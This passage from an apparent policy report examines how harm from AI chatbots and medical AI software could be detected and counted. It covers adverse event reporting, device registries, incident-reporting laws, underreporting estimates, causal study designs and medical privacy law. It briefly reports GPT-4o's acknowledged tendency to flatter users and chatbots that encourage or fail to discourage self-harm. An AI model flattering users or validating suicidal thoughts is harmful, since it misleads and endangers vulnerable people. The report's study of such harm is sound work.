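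Poor performance in one group is hidden in a similar way. For example, software might miss 5% of tumours in most patients but 15% in people over 80, who make up a tenth of patients with tumours. Its overall miss rate would be 6%, which looks fine. A doctor who finds that it missed a tumour in an 85-year-old would see this as an ordinary error, because all such software misses some tumours.

Performance can also decline gradually, a problem engineers call drift. The link between symptoms and disease may change, or the hospital's patients may come to differ from those in the training data. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. Its positive predictive value fell over time and its false alarms increased. Researchers found this by tracking the model's results over a long period, and no single false alarm would have revealed it.

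Some failures produce no event. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it and are unlikely to report a malfunction to its manufacturer. Chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. A single flattering reply from GPT-4o would hardly have counted as a fault, even though the model's tendency to flatter was serious enough for OpenAI to acknowledge it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or the device has moved into new settings. The updates would also cover performance in different groups and whether similar patients get similar results. This is a sensible addition to individual reports, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. The manufacturer would also need the hospital to tell it which predictions were right.

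### The hip implant that a registry caught

A registry that follows every patient can detect patterns that individual reports miss. The best-known example is the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. As the ball rubbed against the socket, it could shed cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Many patients needed a second operation to replace the implant.

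Australia's national joint registry records the exact implant used in almost every hip replacement and links it to any later operation on the same hip. In 2007 the registry reported that surgeons were replacing DePuy's ASR hip implant more often than other implants. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 people had received one. Data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of ASR patients needed another operation within five years.

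The United States had no national joint registry at the time. The FDA had received a few hundred complaints about the implant by 2010, but complaints alone could not show that it failed more often than competing implants. Surgeons could not easily tell either. Suppose a surgeon fits 30 hips of a model that fails in 12% of patients within five years, when 4% is normal. She would expect three or four failures instead of one, and could easily attribute the extra failures to bad luck or difficult patients. A registry with 3,000 of these hips would record about 360 failures instead of 120.

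The registry worked because it recorded how many people received the device, the name of the product and an outcome that was hard to miss. A hospital could collect the same information for X-ray software, but nobody can currently do so for chatbots because no record lists everyone who used a particular version. Even after detection, more than two years passed between the Australian warning and the withdrawal.

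### Device identifiers and Sentinel

The United States has tried to make this kind of comparison possible without a separate registry for every product. Since 2013, FDA rules have phased in a unique device identifier, a code on the label. The first part of the code identifies the manufacturer and model, and a second part can give details such as the batch or serial number. For stand-alone software, the second part gives the version number, which is especially useful for AI because an update can change how a product behaves.

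The code helps only if someone puts it in the patient's record. Insurance claims usually show that a patient had a hip replacement but not which implant. The *BMJ* study therefore suggests adding identifiers to claims and electronic health records. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial that calls active surveillance of routine health data "essential" and gives MAUDE a supporting role.

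The FDA monitors drug safety through its Sentinel network. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them the same query, and they return mostly summary results. For instance, it can ask how many people had a stroke within 90 days of starting a drug and compare the rate with that of people who took an alternative. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to extend the system to devices, but without device identifiers in the data, the FDA often cannot tell one model from another.

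If hospitals recorded the identifier and version of the X-ray software used on every scan, the FDA could compare late cancer diagnoses before and after an update, or between patients over 80 and younger ones. It could then detect drift and uneven performance even if nobody suspected a fault. But a hospital may use the software on every patient, leaving no unexposed patients for comparison. Analysts would then have to compare different hospitals or periods, which may also differ in other ways.

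### Why most chatbots are not medical devices

These duties do not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) explains that regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company that sold a language model as a treatment for depression would have to follow the device rules, but a company that sold the same model as a general assistant usually would not, even if millions of people talked to the model about their depression.

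This gives companies some control over their obligations, since they choose how to describe the product. The boundary does have a purpose, because a test based only on how people use a product could classify search engines and notebooks as medical devices. Bernstein, a law professor, wants regulators to consider a product's health impact instead of its intended purpose, but only for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a human relationship.

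### What AI developers have to report now

Several newer laws do require reports from AI companies, though most would miss the cases described so far.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health and some other serious incidents | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
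| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly linked to catastrophic risk or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | No incident needed; companion chatbot operators report yearly | Annual | July 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as sorting job applicants and AI in many medical devices. The rules for this category were to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after they take effect, manufacturers of AI medical devices will mostly report injuries under Europe's existing device rules.

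The EU's separate duty for the most powerful models matters more here, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to physical or mental health. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could therefore be reportable in Europe. But the developer has to learn of the death first, and the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports.

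SB 53 is aimed at disasters. It defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers some deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, but one user's psychotic episode would not normally qualify.

California's SB 243 deals more directly with AI-related harm. From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals does not measure harm, because it could double if a company made its detector more sensitive, with no change in users' distress. It also doesn't show what happened to users after they were referred.

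In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which brings together reports on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The agency planned to replace MAUDE in May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch does not change companies' reporting duties. Reports may become easier to search, but those that never mentioned AI will be no more informative, and the device rules still exclude the chatbots they excluded before.

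### Reporting and recalls for chatbots

Several researchers want a reporting system designed for AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and expand it as regulators learn. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would also limit compulsory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events, and would rely on voluntary reports, like those ECRI already collects from clinicians, for the rest.

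The scale of chatbot use shows why the list has to be short. OpenAI's 2025 estimates implied that about 1.2 million users a week had conversations pointing to possible suicidal plans or intent. Device manufacturers sent the FDA about 1.3 million initial reports a year during the period the *BMJ* study covered. If each of those users triggered a report, OpenAI alone would send nearly as many in a week as all device manufacturers sent in a year, and investigators would struggle to find the few that described a death.

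The database itself need not be expensive. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* (2026) puts the cost of the FDA's seven old databases at about $37 million a year, and the agency expects their replacement, AEMS, to save about $120 million over five years. Reading and investigating reports costs more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits probably far exceed this, but that depends on how many attacks the reports prevent. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

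A duty limited to deaths, hospital admissions and serious violence would be much cheaper. The developer would have to report such an event within a fixed period of learning about it, whether from a family, a lawyer or a coroner, and preserve the conversation and the model version. As with medical devices, a report should not count as an admission of fault, since companies would otherwise have a reason to wait until they were sure. The *BMJ* findings suggest that regulators would also need to check for late reports and penalise them.

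Bernstein proposes that a regulator should be able to recall AI companions, a power no US agency currently has. She argues that most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and that companies cooperate because the regulator could force them to. A recall would also be easier for a chatbot than for a hip implant, because the company could change or disable a dangerous feature with a remote software update, as carmakers already do to fix some faults.

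Bernstein answers the objection that monitoring would be a burden by arguing that companies already collect the data for advertising and training. They do collect conversations and hours of use, but they cannot see diagnoses, hospital admissions or deaths. A regulator that relied on company data alone might therefore recall a chatbot because people used it for too long, without knowing whether they had come to harm.

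Recalls have other drawbacks. Bernstein acknowledges that some adults with AI companions have been very distressed when an update changed the chatbot's personality, so an abrupt recall could hurt people. A company cannot recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. A remote fix can also destroy evidence. A surgeon can send a failed hip implant to a laboratory, but once a company has replaced a model on its servers, outsiders can no longer test the old one. A recall order should therefore require the company to keep a working copy of the withdrawn version for investigators.

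## Underreporting and tests of cause

A count of AI-related harm from any of these records leaves out most of the harm and does not show whether AI caused the harm it includes. Drug safety and infectious disease researchers have methods for both problems. Few people have tried these methods on AI, but most of the methods could be adapted.

### How 1,000 cases become 42

Underreporting is the gap between the harm that occurs and the harm that someone records or reports. It builds up in stages, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in one region in a year.

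| Stage | People left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Came to harm | 1,000 | |
| Sought care | 400 | 40% |
| Said that AI was involved | 100 | 25% |
| Had it written down | 60 | 60% |
| Turned up in a search | 42 | 70% |

The search finds 70% of the cases written in the records, but the whole system has a sensitivity of 4.2%, so it finds about one in 24 of the cases that occurred.

A perfect search would raise the count only from 42 to 60. If staff asked every patient about AI and 300 of the 400 said it was involved, the count would be 126 with the same note-taking and search. No change to how a hospital writes or searches its notes would count the 600 people who never sought care.

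Those 600 unrecorded people probably differ from the people in the records. Someone whose delusion leads to an arrest is more likely to reach a hospital than someone who stops seeing friends, which would make the recorded cases more severe than the typical one. But some people with severe paranoia avoid doctors.

### Evidence from medicines

Nobody has measured what share of AI-related harm goes unreported, so the best guide is research on side effects of medicines. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had looked intensively for side effects, so they could estimate what share had never reached an official reporting system. The median share was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

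Most serious reactions also went unreported. In five of the general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in five hospital studies the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. A single Australian centre had reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so a low rate isn't inevitable.

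Newer evidence is consistent with this. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compared two ways of finding side effects of cancer drugs in China. Active monitoring found 160 reactions, while spontaneous reporting found 50. Most of the difference was in mild reactions (95 against 15). The gap was smaller for severe reactions (20 against 15). Active monitoring also found reactions 6.5 days sooner on average.

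*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew they had a duty to report adverse drug reactions. Attitudes also affect reporting, according to the 2009 review that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

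Underreporting is probably worse for chatbots than for medicines, because chatbot use leaves no prescription in the file. Scaling up recorded chatbot cases using the rate for medicines would be unreliable, because that rate varies widely between studies. If 94% of cases were missing, 42 recorded cases would imply 700 real ones. Even the middle half of the drug studies, with rates from 82% to 98%, would give totals from about 230 to 2,100, a ninefold range.

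### Estimating the cases nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the data themselves. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If almost none of the second catch is marked, the lake must hold many more fish than they have caught.

Epidemiologists use two lists of patients instead of two catches. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* gives the usual version, Chapman's formula:

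*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases on each list, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. Adding the ones reduces bias when the numbers are small.

Suppose a hospital search finds 40 cases and a voluntary registry has 25, with five people on both lists, for a total of 60 known cases. The formula gives 41 × 26 / 6 − 1, or about 177 cases, so about 117 are on neither list and the hospital search has found 23% of the total. The estimate is very rough because it depends on only five matches. A formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% confidence interval of 70 to 283.

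Even a rough estimate of underreporting can reveal a weak surveillance system. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* examined how an Italian region tracked sudden limb weakness in children, a possible sign of polio, and estimated that routine phone surveillance had found only about 14% of cases.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. A family that persuades a doctor to write "ChatGPT" in the notes is probably also more likely to contact a registry. That would create extra matches and make the total look too small. The opposite can happen too. If a psychiatrist has already helped, a family may see no need for a support group, and the total will look too large. With the same two lists, the number of matches changes the answer a great deal:

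| People on both lists | Known cases | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 354 |
| 5 | 60 | 177 |
| 12 | 53 | 81 |

Two lists alone can't show which of these situations applies. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources, so that analysts can test whether some pairs overlap too much. Only one of the studies it reviewed used three.

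For AI, analysts would also have to recognise the same person on both lists. Nobody could match the anonymised Human Line Project accounts with hospital files, for example. Capture-recapture also cannot count people who have no chance of being on any list, such as a man who has told nobody about his chatbot.

Databases built from news stories are particularly poorly suited to estimating missing cases by comparing sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges aviation accident records from many countries, omits a planned estimate of missing accidents that relied on a comparison with two global compilations. The corpus already contained copies of both, so the comparison would have tested the data against itself. A match between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor may likewise show only that both picked up the same story, and a death that no journalist covered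 is unlikely to be in either.

### Why a count goes up

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by an increase in harm. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, a study of two lung drugs, warns that media coverage can lead to overreporting of some side effects and make a drug look riskier than it is.

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them and what share of the harm gets recorded. For example, the count would triple if any one of these tripled and the other two stayed the same.

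| | Users | Harmed per 100,000 users | Share recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 50 | 4% | 20 |
| More news coverage | 1 million | 50 | 12% | 60 |
| More users | 3 million | 50 | 4% | 60 |
| A more harmful product | 1 million | 150 | 4% | 60 |

Reports can triple because of news coverage, without any more people being harmed. They can also triple because the product has three times as many users, in which case three times as many people have been harmed, even though the product is no more dangerous than before.

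Dates can help separate these explanations. A newspaper story prompts people to report harm that happened months earlier, so the number of reports jumps while the dates of the harm stay spread out. If an update made a chatbot more dangerous, the harm should cluster after the update. This comparison works only if the record includes both the date of the report and the date the harm began, and many of the Human Line Project accounts did not include the date the harm began.

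Report counts also can't show how common a harm is without the number of people exposed. In *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026) searched for FDA reports about two devices that treat high blood pressure by damaging nerves near the kidneys. They found 19 reports about one device and 14 about the other, but no reliable figure for how many patients had been treated with either. By contrast, in trials of the device with 19 reports, three of 293 treated patients (1.0%) had major adverse events, a rate doctors can compare with the rates for other treatments.

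Choosing a denominator for chatbots is harder than counting operations. A general assistant might have 10 million users who each spend an hour a week on it, while a companion app has 1 million users who each spend ten hours. If each product has 20 cases, the companion app has ten times as many cases per user but the same number per hour. A regulator comparing products might want the rate per user, while someone studying whether long sessions are dangerous would want the rate per hour.

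### Pairing harm with exposure

Complete data on AI use rarely exist, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a way to work with partial data. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods.

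Direct measurements are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the framework recommends giving no estimate. This is a good rule because missing data could otherwise be mistaken for an absence of harm.

The two trends then put the problem in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
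|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

The main case study is about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Exposure means a conversation in which a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm means such a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user is injured.

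Exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%. The framework classifies this as "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The label could mislead, because the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. The framework includes a warning that its categories don't measure the absolute scale of harm.

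The result is also weaker than it looks. The harm and exposure totals both start from the same estimate of risky conversations, which relies on OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have them. To get the harm total, the case study applies failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which fall from about 60% in early 2025 to 8% by the end of the year. User numbers largely cancel out when one total is divided by the other, so the improvement mostly restates OpenAI's test results. Those tests used particularly challenging conversations, and the case study applies their results to every company's chatbots. Its simulation also treats the errors in the two totals as independent, although the totals share most of their inputs, so the 58.6% deserves little weight.

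The case study is more convincing on the limits of news databases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only three incidents, with four people harmed. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two entries about large numbers of conversations or chatbots, one of which was a report of OpenAI's own statistics.

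Comparing whole years can also hide short episodes. If an update made a chatbot dangerous for three weeks before the company reversed it, the yearly trend might barely change.

Hospitals could use the same approach with real outcomes. A region could estimate what fraction of adults who use a chatbot every week have a psychiatric admission each year to which AI probably contributed. Reviewers would identify the cases, and the number of users would come from an annual survey. The share of cases recorded would still have to stay fairly stable from year to year.

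### Comparing reports with one another

Drug safety researchers use disproportionality analysis to find unusual patterns in reports without needing to know how many people took each drug. They check whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

Suppose a registry has 500 reports about chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
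|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Delusions make up 30% of the reports about chatbot A and 10% of the reports about the others. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares, so it is (30 × 360) / (70 × 40), or about 3.9.

*Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*, a study of asthma and allergy drugs, counted a result as a potential signal if there were at least three reports, both ratios were above 2, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 1. Chatbot A would meet these criteria, but *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) warns that such measures can produce too many false signals.

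A high ratio does not mean a high risk. If 50 of the 70 other reports about chatbot A concerned a billing fault that the company then fixed, the next year might bring the same 30 reports of delusions but only 20 others. The ratio would double to 6 with no change in delusions. Publicity can also distort the ratio, especially if journalists link one product with one kind of harm.

The hardest choice for AI is what to compare a product with. The allergy study compared each drug with two others of the same class, which would be like comparing one chatbot with its rivals. That could reveal that one chatbot is unusual, but if every chatbot caused delusions equally often, all the ratios would be 1. Comparing versions of the same chatbot would similarly miss a harm that all the versions share. To find a harm common to all chatbots, a registry would need reports about other products, such as search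 engines or social media. Few people would think of reporting those to an AI registry, so a general registry for digital products might work better.

Researchers could also check whether delusions are more common in hospital notes that mention ChatGPT than in those that mention YouTube. But doctors may have different reasons for writing down each name, so a difference would justify little more than a closer reading of the notes.

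### Tests that don't need to know who used AI

None of these methods shows what would have happened without AI, and expert judgement of individual cases can be wrong even in good conditions. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* gives an example from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged five deaths to be related to treatment, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

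One alternative is to look for changes across the whole population when the available AI changes. If a new model makes people ill, admissions should rise after its release and fall after a company withdraws it, or during an outage if the harm is quick. Analysts would need only dates and admission totals, even if no doctor had recorded that a patient used ChatGPT.

Chatbot outages can help test whether chatbots cause harm, because their timing is usually unrelated to users' health. They would suit harms that happen quickly, such as poisonings after bad advice, and analysts could combine many outages to get enough data. They would work less well for a delusion that has built up over weeks, which will not disappear during a four-hour outage. Users can also switch to another chatbot, which would weaken the test.

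Withdrawals last longer. Sixth Tone describes one that followed new Chinese rules against services that encourage emotional dependence. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features at once when the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Doubao had 26 million monthly users in May 2024, although not all of them would have used companions.

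This could be a useful natural experiment, but the results would be hard to interpret. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* describes users' distress at the change. So admissions might rise at first because people had lost a companion, even if they later fell because people were less dependent. Many users may also have continued in the sister app. Nobody appears to have published a study of clinical records around an AI release, outage or withdrawal.

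The bigger problem is that small effects are hard to detect in large totals. In a country with 10,000 emergency psychiatric admissions a month, chance alone will often move the total by up to 200 in either direction (twice the square root of 10,000), and holidays and bed closures will move it further. If a new AI model caused 50 extra admissions a month, or 600 a year, the monthly totals would not reveal them.

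An increase can be easier to detect in a narrower group. Suppose 25 of those 50 extra admissions were first psychotic episodes in people under 35, and that group normally has 150 admissions a month. A rise to 175 would be borderline in one month but clear if it lasted for six. Researchers should choose the group and the date before they look at the data. If they test 20 groups in which nothing has changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

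Researchers can also use a comparison group. If a company releases a product in one country a year earlier than in another, researchers can check whether admissions rose more in the first country than in the second. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect both countries equally.

### Tests that need dates of use

Researchers can detect much smaller effects if they know when each patient used AI. The self-controlled case series, a method from vaccine and drug safety, uses only people who had the outcome and compares different periods in each person's life. Family history, sex and childhood can't explain a difference between those periods, because they stay the same throughout.

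Suppose a study covers 60 people who each had one psychiatric admission during 50 weeks of records. Each person began using a chatbot daily at some point, and researchers treat the next ten weeks as the risk period. If chatbots made no difference, about 12 of the 60 admissions should fall in those ten weeks. If 24 did, the rate would be 2.4 admissions a week in the risk period, about 2.7 times the rate of 0.9 a week in the other 40 weeks.

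Heavy chatbot use would produce the same pattern if it were an early symptom of mania, so researchers would have to date the first symptoms as well as the admission. The standard method also assumes that the outcome does not affect later chatbot use, but an admission can. For example, staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into the London man's care plan.

No one knows how long the risk period should be, either. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from the media in which harm followed anything from less than 48 hours to months of use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk tends to build over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital after seven days of confusion and total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going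 back three months. A two-week risk period starting with the first message would have missed her case, but one based on a sudden increase in messages might have caught it.

A case-control study is easier to organise. Researchers could interview 200 people with a first psychotic episode and 400 similar people without one. They should ask each patient about chatbot use up to a date before their first symptoms, and each person in the comparison group about use up to an equivalent date. If 60 people in each group had used a chatbot for hours a day, the odds ratio would be (60 × 340) / (140 × 60), or about 2.4.

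Relying on memory is the main weakness, because a family looking for an explanation will go through the past year more carefully than a family with nothing to explain. Screen-time records or the dates on saved chats would be more reliable.

Linking medical records to dated chat logs would be the strongest option. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their logs. Privacy law limits linking these records without consent, but researchers could start with patients who agree to share their chat histories.

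Some studies have data on use over time, but none found so far uses clinical records. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who wrote "my Replika", referring to a companion chatbot. They compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of these users with people who had posted about general chatbots, voice assistants, or neither.

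Language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% more common among the Replika users than in the three matched groups, and it also increased relative to all three in a difference-in-differences analysis. Language suggesting loneliness rose as well, but users also wrote more about other people, which is a favorable sign.

The study shows that such a design is feasible, but it doesn't settle the question of cause. People may first post long after they start using Replika, and they may turn to a companion because their lives are already getting worse. The software that classified the posts could also have mistaken a remark such as "my Replika makes me less lonely" for a sign of loneliness.

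*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed them again about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 users (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots.

Two survey studies of American adults show how much study design matters. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may make people depressed, or depressed people may use more AI. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, tried to separate these explanations by analysing repeated surveys as if they were a clinical trial, looking at people's AI use at the start and how their symptoms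 changed afterwards.

Frequent users did no worse than others. The difference was −0.18 points on a 0-to-27 depression scale (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). Only 16% of the 19,099 participants returned for follow-up, so the people who became most unwell may be missing. Even so, the result is evidence against a large average effect.

A survey of average scores provides very little evidence about rare harm. If frequent use raised the score of one user in a thousand by ten points and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by 0.01 points, far too little for such a survey to detect. Yet among 100 million frequent users, 100,000 people would be affected. To study them, researchers would do better to start with patients already in hospital and look back at their use of AI.

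## Privacy law and access to records

Researchers studying patients' past use of AI need their medical records and, ideally, their chatbot conversations. A hospital asked for these records has to consider who wants them, why, and how easily a patient could be identified. Chatbot developers have fewer rules to follow, but they rarely share conversations with health researchers.

### Who is asking

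The main American law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. Its privacy rule binds health insurers, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle records for them. They normally need a patient's written permission to share records for purposes other than care, payment and administration. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, in the government's online copy of federal regulations (eCFR), lists the exceptions.

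Under the public health exception, a hospital may send identifiable records to a public health authority that has legal power to collect them to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. The exception expressly covers surveillance. A public health authority is a federal, state, local or tribal agency with an official mandate for public health, or anyone acting under a contract or grant of authority from one, according to the definition reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the American law firm Bricker Graydon. CDC and state health departments qualify. A university could qualify if a health department hired it to count cases, but not if its researchers acted on their own initiative. A support group like the Human Line Project would not qualify.

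HIPAA allows clinicians to report cases to a state health department without patients' permission, as long as the department has the authority to collect such reports. Under this exception, a psychiatrist in Ohio could report three patients who developed delusions while using the same chatbot. Her hospital could also refuse, because HIPAA doesn't require the disclosure. States can make reports compulsory, as they do for measles, but none appears to have done so for harm from AI.

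The psychiatrist might prefer to tell the chatbot's developer, which could fix the problem. HIPAA's exception for reports to companies covers only FDA-regulated products, and only reports to the company responsible for the product. If X-ray software missed a tumour, a hospital could send the manufacturer identifiable details to help it investigate. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally an FDA-regulated product, so the exception doesn't obviously apply. If the developer also sold a medical device, the exception would cover reports about the device but not about the chatbot.

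She could ask the patients to sign a permission form, or help them report the problem themselves, since HIPAA does not bind patients. She could also send an account with no identifying details, though the developer might then be unable to find the conversation.

A separate exception lets hospitals give records to coroners and medical examiners so that they can identify a dead person, determine the cause of death or carry out other legal duties. It does not give researchers access to the reports that coroners then write. That access depends mostly on state law.

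### What the request is for

The same search through hospital notes can count as surveillance or research, depending largely on who ordered it. Federally funded research on people must follow the Common Rule, which often requires an ethics review. NIH's *Public Health Surveillance Exclusions* explains that surveillance falls outside the rule if a public health authority conducts, requests or authorises it and it is necessary to investigate a possible health problem. The regulation's examples include increases in injuries from consumer products, which could arguably include chatbots.

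Hospitals and universities cannot use this exclusion on their own. UCSF's *Public Health Surveillance vs. Research* cites draft federal guidance under which universities, healthcare organisations and non-profits are not public health authorities. An advisory committee to the US health department, HHS, also wants officials to read the exclusion narrowly, and notes that a research grant is not a "grant of authority". A hospital that searches its notes and publishes the results, as Vanderbilt did, should therefore expect its work to count as research.

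HIPAA lets hospitals release identifiable records for research without asking each patient if an ethics board or a privacy board approves a waiver. A privacy board must include someone with no connection to the hospital or the study, and no member with a conflict of interest may take part in the review.

Before they have a waiver, researchers may look through records to plan a study, provided that they take no identifiable information out of the hospital. A team could find out whether ChatGPT appears in 20 notes or 2,000 before spending months on a protocol. Research that uses only dead people's records needs no waiver either, although the hospital can ask for proof of death.

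### Therapy and addiction records

A therapist's private notes may contain the best description of how someone used a chatbot. They count as psychotherapy notes under HIPAA if they analyse what was discussed in counselling and the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. Under the privacy rule in eCFR's *Security and Privacy*, neither the public health exception nor a research waiver is enough to obtain these notes without the patient's permission, although a coroner can receive them without it. Most psychiatric notes are in the main record and don't have this protection, so a search for "ChatGPT" could still include them.

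Addiction clinics that receive federal support must follow stricter rules under 42 CFR Part 2. Without the patient's consent, they can give a health department only de-identified records, though they may give identifiable ones to an approved researcher. The health department could then have too little information to judge a case. For example, if a man became psychotic after taking ketamine and talking to a chatbot all night, the addiction clinic might have the best evidence about the ketamine. These rules usually don't cover notes from a general emergency department.

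### How much detail to release

Under HIPAA, a limited data set falls between a full record and a de-identified one. It leaves out names, street addresses and record numbers but can keep exact dates. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it.

The most common method of de-identification, called safe harbor, removes 18 types of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. A hospital can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, which may let the hospital keep more of this information.

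| | Full record | Limited data set | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and record numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Dates of symptoms and admission | Exact | Exact | Year only |
| Location | Full address | Town and postcode | State, and usually three digits of the postcode |
| Shows whether chatbot use came first | Yes, if someone recorded the dates | Yes, if someone recorded the dates | Only if the two began in different years |

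A limited data set is usually the best choice for counting cases because it preserves the order of events. If someone started using a chatbot in March and became ill in May, safe harbor would reduce both dates to the same year.

A hospital can share a limited data set with recipients other than public health authorities, but only for research, public health or certain hospital operations. It might therefore be able to send one to a chatbot developer. The data use agreement would prohibit the developer from matching a patient to an account, so the developer could learn that harm had occurred but couldn't find the conversation.

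### European law and the Danish search

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless an exception in Article 9 applies. One exception is explicit consent. Others cover public health and scientific research, but they depend on EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Under the GDPR, countries can therefore permit searches of psychiatric notes without consent, so a hospital has to check its own country's law.

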